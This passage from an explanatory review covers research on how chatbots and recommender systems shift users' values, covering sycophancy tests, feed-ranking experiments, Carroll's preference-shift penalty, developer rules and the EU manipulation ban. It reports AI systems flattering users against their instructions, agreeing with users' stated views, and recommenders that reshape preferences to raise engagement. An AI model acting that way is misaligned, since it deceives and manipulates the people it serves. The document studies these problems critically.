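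D = 1 − log(average of T / T₍u,v₎) / log T,

where T is the number of ideas in the whole tree and T₍u,v₎ is the size of the smallest cluster that contains both of two randomly chosen ideas. If the ideas are all unrelated, D is 1. If the tree holds a million ideas and every pair shares a cluster of 1,000, D is 0.5.

Diversity fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The researchers also looked at the three dates with enough data on which the website switched to a newer version of a model. They reasoned that most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend on those dates would point to the new version. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards on all three dates. Other measures of diversity gave mixed results for one of the dates. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates suggested that new versions reduced diversity,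 but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues describe these results as partly supporting their hypothesis and call the evidence early-stage. The support for a feedback loop may be weaker than that. A bend in the trend suggests that something changed when the new version was released, but new versions differ in many ways. If one refused more political questions, for example, users would soon ask fewer of them, and the ideas in their messages would become less varied without any change in their opinions. The researchers also didn't observe whether the new versions had learned from people influenced by earlier ones, which a feedback loop requires.

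A company could test the effect of a new version by giving it to a random half of its users. To test the feedback loop between the chatbot and its users, it would need two versions that differed only in whether their training included recent conversations with users. It would also have to ask users what they believe and value, because the topics they raise with a chatbot are a poor guide to either.

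*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that badly harmed their followers tended to die out with the communities that held them. If AI systems come to write, recommend and even consume much of a society's culture, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. People might make more art than ever but have less say over which values their society passes on. Kulveit and colleagues present this as a possible future and accept that culture already shapes what people want. The old limit was weak, though, since many harmful customs lasted for centuries.

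### What users say they want

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) reanalysed survey answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, who had described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%. The most often rejected trait was being "influential", which 18% opposed and only 1% wanted. Many of those opposed said that an AI should leave decisions to the user.

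That 18% includes people who objected to political or cultural bias, because the researchers put bias and attempts to influence users in the same category. But the researchers didn't ask about influence specifically, so the other 82% didn't necessarily accept it. Two people categorised the same answers and agreed only moderately.

Some respondents wanted things that could make a chatbot more influential. One asked for answers that fit their religious views, and others wanted the chatbot to validate their feelings. Someone can sincerely ask for the truth and still give a thumbs up to a chatbot that confirms a false belief, because the belief feels true at the time.

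No respondent asked for social recognition, but the question was about how an AI should behave, not what users hoped to get from it. People may still want chatbots to help them gain status.

### Social comparison and AI use

*The Comparative Trap* (2026) comes closer to the subject of status. Zhang and Lee surveyed 396 users of generative AI in China, of whom 97% were aged 19 to 35 and 86% had a degree. Participants rated how much they habitually compare their abilities with those of others, and how problematic and hard to control their AI use had become. People who compared themselves more tended to report more problematic use. The correlation was 0.46, so differences in one rating could account for about a fifth of the differences in the other.

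Zhang and Lee suggest that people who often compare themselves with others worry about falling behind colleagues who use AI, and so come to feel they can't do without it. In their statistical model, a one standard deviation increase in comparison is directly associated with a 0.24 standard deviation increase in problematic use, and with a further increase of about 0.23 through fear of missing out and its effects. This would fit a status race, in which each person uses more AI because others do.

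Everyone answered all the questions at one time, so the survey can't show whether comparison or problematic use came first. Zhang and Lee treat comparison as a stable trait that leads to problematic use. Heavy use might instead encourage comparison, if people keep seeing what others produce with AI. A competitive workplace could cause both. Some of the correlation may come from people who give high marks to every statement, a habit that researchers correct for in Schwartz's questionnaire. A statistical model that fits the data well doesn't establish the direction of causation, because a model with some causes and effects swapped could fit about as well.

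The survey therefore can't show that AI makes people compare themselves more, and it wasn't designed to. It measured people's habit of comparing themselves with others, not how much status they wanted or had. Researchers could learn more by giving AI tools to a random half of the teams in a company and asking everyone, before and several months after, how often they compared themselves with colleagues and what they would give up to outrank them.

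## Tests of safeguards and design rules

Telling people about an AI system's influence has done little to protect them. Warnings did not help users of slanted writing assistants, and people were no less swayed by a reply when they believed an AI had written it. Most other safeguards change the system itself. Researchers have tested some for months on real platforms, some in a single sitting, and some only on simulated users.

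### Feeds that promote different posts

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually long test of alternative feeds meant to reduce hostility between political parties. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X when they used a computer. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep the platforms' own ranking or to get one of five alternatives. Two of these promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or careful reasoning, and one also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added posts that broke political stereotypes, posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, or news from 95 credible sources.

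Across all five alternatives, hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Only the feed that demoted outrage and the one that added news had significant effects individually. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one result at the usual 5% threshold could be chance, but the shorter experiment on X found a similar effect of about 2 degrees.

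With the change, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations), mostly in the groups that got extra news or stereotype-breaking posts. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. A company could therefore reduce hostility a little without people spending much less time on its platform.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because writers would then have a reason to post differently. That is plausible but untested. The number of respondents fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, although the researchers found no significant differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed.

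The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment with similar aims. A feed designed to bridge political divides brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. A feed ranked for "intelligence" made their factual judgements more accurate than an engagement-based feed did. Both experiments measured attitudes and beliefs, not what people want from life.

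### Value controls and scores beside likes

Another approach tries to reduce the mismatch between people's values and their feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's nineteen values, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The feed ranks posts by

Σ wᵢvᵢ,

where wᵢ is the user's weight for value i and vᵢ is the post's score on it. Suppose someone sets caring to 1, achievement to −1 and everything else to 0. A colleague's boast that scores 5 for achievement and 1 for caring gets −4 and sinks down the feed.

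The researchers asked 250 people to pick out the feed that followed their settings when it appeared beside X's own. People who had changed one value succeeded 73% of the time and those who had changed more than one 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the 47 people who could adjust all nineteen values, the new feeds gained much more content about concern for others than about success and power. The study did not test whether using such a feed affected people.

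In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offered X users 78 values and concluded that people need a large selection to express what they want. A longer list doesn't settle how to trade one value off against another, and *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how users make these trade-offs.

In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) kept the likes on comments and added an AI's score to counteract the pull of popular but unconstructive comments. GPT-4o rated Reddit comments from 0 to 10 for qualities such as kindness, meaning and civic participation. They selected comments whose popularity didn't match the AI's rating, showed 496 Americans four of them on each of four topics, and asked which they would most like to post.

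| Scores shown | People who chose a comment the AI rated highly |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2% |
| Popularity only | 50.9% |
| AI rating only | 83.5% |
| Both | 68.5% |

Wu and Zhao emphasise the rise from 50.9% to 68.5% when the AI's rating appeared beside the popularity score. But people did almost as well with no scores at all, so hiding the likes would have achieved nearly the same result without anyone having to define a good comment. The AI's rating could also become a new mark of status that people compete for. Participants picked from ready-made comments, so the study doesn't show how such ratings would change what people write.

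### Assistants that ask questions

Koralus hopes that assistants which question people will protect their epistemic autonomy. The trials so far give this idea mixed support.

The trial closest to the case of the job offer tested a four-day programme of career reflection. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) describes its results and analyses its conversations. Some participants talked with an assistant built on GPT-4o, and others answered nearly the same questions in a written survey. In the larger of two studies (224 people completed it), those who had used the assistant ended up less committed to their career plans, doubted them more and had a weaker sense of purpose. They were also more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring more options. All these differences were small (0.04 to 0.13 on a standardised scale). They aren't necessarily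 bad, because a person heading for the wrong career benefits from doubting it.

Nepal and colleagues then examined all 17,930 turns of conversation from the two studies. The assistant had instructions not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half its turns and almost never challenged them. It did follow rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on the length of its replies. Praise was not linked to any outcome. The survey posed each decision once, while the assistant asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. Their doubt may have come first, because people who were already unsure would hesitate more and be asked more often. A trial that randomly varied how often the assistant asked would settle this.

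Questions can also change opinions. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 people on a platform for political discussion. On one issue, gun regulation related to mental health, people with extreme positions moderated their views more after an AI asked them to spell out their supporting arguments than after reflective writing or help with grammar. More moderate views aren't necessarily more autonomous, though. Koralus judges autonomy by whether a view would survive further questions, and some extreme views might. An assistant whose questions moved everyone towards the middle would itself be influencing their opinions.

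People don't always feel more in control when an assistant asks them questions. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people felt less agency and control when they replied to emails by answering an AI's questions than when they wrote alone or gave the AI instructions. The test statistics imply only 12 participants, so this is weak evidence.

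*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares an assistant that recommended investment decisions with one that commented on the user's own written reasoning. One participant admitted to thinking a bit less when given recommendations. According to the paper, specific advice is easier to act on but leaves people less room for their own reasoning.

An assistant that never recommends anything still chooses which subjects to bring up. Rahman and colleagues told their chatbots to act as thinking partners, yet talking to them briefly increased the weight people gave to achievement and power. Designers who want to protect people's values would need to check which subjects an assistant asks about, as well as whether it gives advice.

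### Making assistants less sycophantic

One simple remedy for sycophancy is a written instruction to avoid it. The "objective" chatbot in Naveed and Fain's experiments was instructed to put accuracy first, point out problems in the user's reasoning, and keep to its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. Naveed and Fain also compared this chatbot with the ordinary model on standard tests.

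| Test | Ordinary model | Told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the answer that matched the user's stated view (neutral is 50%) | 71.7% | 54.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing without question | 50.5% | 20.3% |
| Gave the right answer after repeated pressure to change it | 59.6% | 81.9% |
| Answered general knowledge questions correctly | 54.3% | 53.0% |

The instruction made the model much less sycophantic and barely reduced its general knowledge. But none of these tests measures the one-sided choice of examples that caused most of the harm in Batista and Griffiths's number game. A model could pass them all and still mention only a user's successes when she asks whether she is ready for a senior job.

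Users rated this version lower than the ordinary model, by 0.78 points on a five-point scale for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The instruction may have changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed, so users may have disliked its manner rather than its disagreement. If so, developers could fix the problem by making an accurate assistant warmer.

Some people seem to want the agreement itself. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people tried three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. The other 45% preferred one of the other two, so a company that offered a choice might keep many of its users.

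An assistant that agrees less with users can influence their views more. People who talked to the more accurate version moved further towards disagreeing with the proposals under discussion, such as a ban on single-use plastics, than people who used the ordinary model. Naveed and Fain point out that this shift isn't necessarily towards a correct view.

Developers could instead try to remove sycophancy from the human judgements they use for training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of such judgements. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Discarding every validating answer would therefore remove many good ones, and it would be better to look for cases where raters rewarded agreement with a false claim.

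### Penalising changes in preferences

None of these remedies directly stops a recommender from earning more clicks by changing what its users want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a method to prevent this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, but they have tested it only on simulated users.

It starts with a model of how users change. A list of numbers uₜ represents a user's preferences at time t, and another list x describes an item, such as a video. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them up gives uₜ·x, the item's value to her. Nobody can observe uₜ, so the researchers assume a rule that connects it to her choices: the chance that she picks an item from those on offer is proportional to

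e^(β uₜ·x),

where β measures how consistently she picks what she likes. They then train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's next preferences, and training adjusts it until those preferences, combined with the rule, predict the choices people really made.

The researchers can then predict how a new recommender would affect people before anyone uses it. The network estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender offers her some items, and the simulation picks one for her. The simulation adds that choice to her history and repeats the process.

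Carroll and colleagues next define some preference changes as safe, using two reference points. One is u₀, the preferences the user started with. The other is nₜ, the preferences she would have developed by time t if the recommender had shown her items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. They argue that a recommender is less likely to do damage if it stays close to these reference points, but they don't claim that these are the only good ways for preferences to change.

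Finally, they train the recommender to maximise

Σ (xₜ·uₜ + xₜ·u₀ + xₜ·nₜ),

where xₜ is the item the user picks at time t. Three versions of the person now score each item: who she is, who she was, and who she would have been with random recommendations. Suppose a feed has turned a cooking enthusiast into a fan of political quarrels. A clip of a quarrel might get 2 points from her present self and −1 from each of the others, a total of 0. If a cooking clip gets 1 point from each, it wins with 3. Turning her into a fan of quarrels no longer pays.

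The simulation compared recommenders that planned ahead with ones that considered only the next choice. The table shows the average scores over whole sessions.

| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
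| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead drove users towards one set of preferences that made their choices more predictable and increased engagement. With the penalty, their preferences stayed much closer to the reference points. Engagement fell by 30%, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. More encouragingly, engagement with the penalised recommender was only 8% lower than with one that considers only the next choice.

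These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the recommenders were trained on the learned model instead, the penalised planner still had a far higher total (15.52, compared with 3.36 without a penalty). But the learned model estimated the unpenalised total at 7.17. A company that relied on such a model might therefore underestimate the harm a manipulative recommender does, though it would still have ranked the two recommenders correctly.

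The researchers also designed the simulated users so that a recommender could benefit from changing them. Real people may change in more complicated ways, and nobody knows the rule that connects their preferences to their choices.

Even with a perfect model, someone would have to choose the reference points. Using a person's starting preferences discourages all change, including changes that come with growing up. Using random recommendations allows change but isn't neutral. If most of a platform's videos are about luxury holidays, a random selection will be too, and the method will treat the tastes that selection produces as natural. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to know how a person would change if she could consider everything available and choose freely, but nobody can observe that.

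### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin object that using natural shifts as the standard ignores what users think about changing. A penalty for departing from those shifts would discourage a recommender from helping someone who hates mushrooms but wants to like them. Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders learn and respect people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences.

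One proposal is for a recommender to ask permission before showing something likely to change a person's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. Another is for it to tell her what it has inferred, for example that she likes musicals from the 1970s, and let her say whether that is a taste she recognises or a passing phase.

Ashton and Franklin's paper makes a proposal but doesn't test it. Asking a user's permission also requires predicting how the content would change her, so it depends on a user model like Carroll's. The value sliders are a partial test, because they show that people can state priorities and get a feed that recognisably follows them. But the sliders record what someone wants to see, which may differ from who she wants to become. For example, a person trying to care less about money might still enjoy watching videos about it.

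Frequent requests for permission could become a burden, and the career assistant's repeated questions show that even well-meant requests may have drawbacks. Asking a few questions at the start, recording the answers and repeating the questions once a year would be less intrusive. The first answers would also preserve the woman's views from before her chatbot influenced them, which would make it harder to justify a change by citing approval that the chatbot itself had produced.

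### Developers' rules for assistants

AI companies also publish rules for their models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to flatter people or encourage reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Claude also must not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. Anthropic adds, as a test, that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

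In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic or steer users in pursuit of an agenda. It lists selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints among the possible forms of steering.

The woman's chatbot kept beginning with her career, which can fairly be called selective emphasis. But it had no evident agenda, and a model can't be uncomfortable disclosing a slant it isn't aware of. She would also endorse her reliance on it, since she is glad of the result. The rules against flattery might apply to its warmer replies to plans for promotion. Overall, a slow and unintended shift in values seems to fall under the spirit of these rules more than their wording.

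A rule also protects people only if the model follows it. The career assistant's designers told it not to flatter, but it did, and nobody noticed until researchers read the transcripts. That assistant ran on an older model with a short prompt, so newer models trained on detailed rules may do better. But reading the woman's conversations one at a time probably wouldn't reveal the slant, because each would look fine on its own. To detect it, a company would have to compare how often its assistant raises careers, relationships and other concerns across thousands of similar requests.

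### The European Union's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The main ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
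- She makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies that break these bans up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or grades students. It did not propose delaying the bans on manipulation.

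The woman's case would probably fall outside the main ban. Her chatbot told her nothing false, and nobody designed it to manipulate her. It may have led her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, but mainly by changing what she wanted, and a court might find that she was as well informed as before. Harm would also be hard to prove, because she earns more and says she is happier, although the Act's preamble does mention harms that build up over time. A company that secretly trained its chatbot to make lonely users dependent on it would much more clearly fall under the ban.

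### The missing safeguard for status competition

None of these proposals is aimed at competition for status. The value sliders come closest, because users can choose to see fewer posts about achievement, power, wealth and reputation. Their designers didn't test whether seeing fewer of these posts made people compare themselves with others less or spend less on displaying status. Correcting applicants' beliefs about AI assessors reduced strategic display, but the applicants would still compete for the same places.

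Most of these safeguards also work on one person at a time, which makes them poorly suited to status competition. A student who turns down the achievement slider still has classmates who judge her by the old standards, just as a student who leaves TikTok alone still has classmates who use it. Carroll's penalty has the same limitation, because its random-feed baseline estimates how one user would change if her own feed were different but the feeds of the people she compares herself with stayed the same. A safeguard against status races would probably have to cover a whole school, workplace or platform at once, for example by hiding like counts from everyone.

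### Who decides which changes are good

All these safeguards depend on someone's judgement about how people should change. Stray and colleagues counted it as progress when people felt less hostile to the other party, but a person who thinks that party threatens her rights may consider her anger justified. Wu and Zhao's AI gave a sarcastic comment 3 out of 10 and an encouraging one 7, although satire can be useful in politics. The designers of a safeguard could gain the same power over people's values that they set out to limit. Koralus fears that AI systems which nudge whole populations towards approved choices would lead to a soft form of totalitarianism, even if each nudge were well meant.

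One reply is that companies already make these decisions. A feed that rewards angry replies favours some values over others, even if its engineers don't think of it that way. Koralus doubts arguments of this kind, because not everything that shapes our choices was designed. Many old cities, for example, grew street by street without a planner. But feeds differ from these cities because their engineers decide what to reward and can measure the results.

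Another reply is to let users decide. This gives them more say, but someone still has to write the options and choose the default settings. It also doesn't protect people whose wishes the system has already changed. Stray and colleagues instead limit their aim to making political conflict more constructive, without trying to end it or produce agreement.

The objection is strongest against safeguards that steer people towards a particular outcome, such as moderate opinions or greater concern for others. It is weaker against those that only remove a pressure, such as hiding likes or no longer rewarding an assistant for flattery. The woman's chatbot could discuss her career and her partner in random order. Its designers would still have to choose which considerations to include, but they wouldn't need a view on how ambitious she should be.
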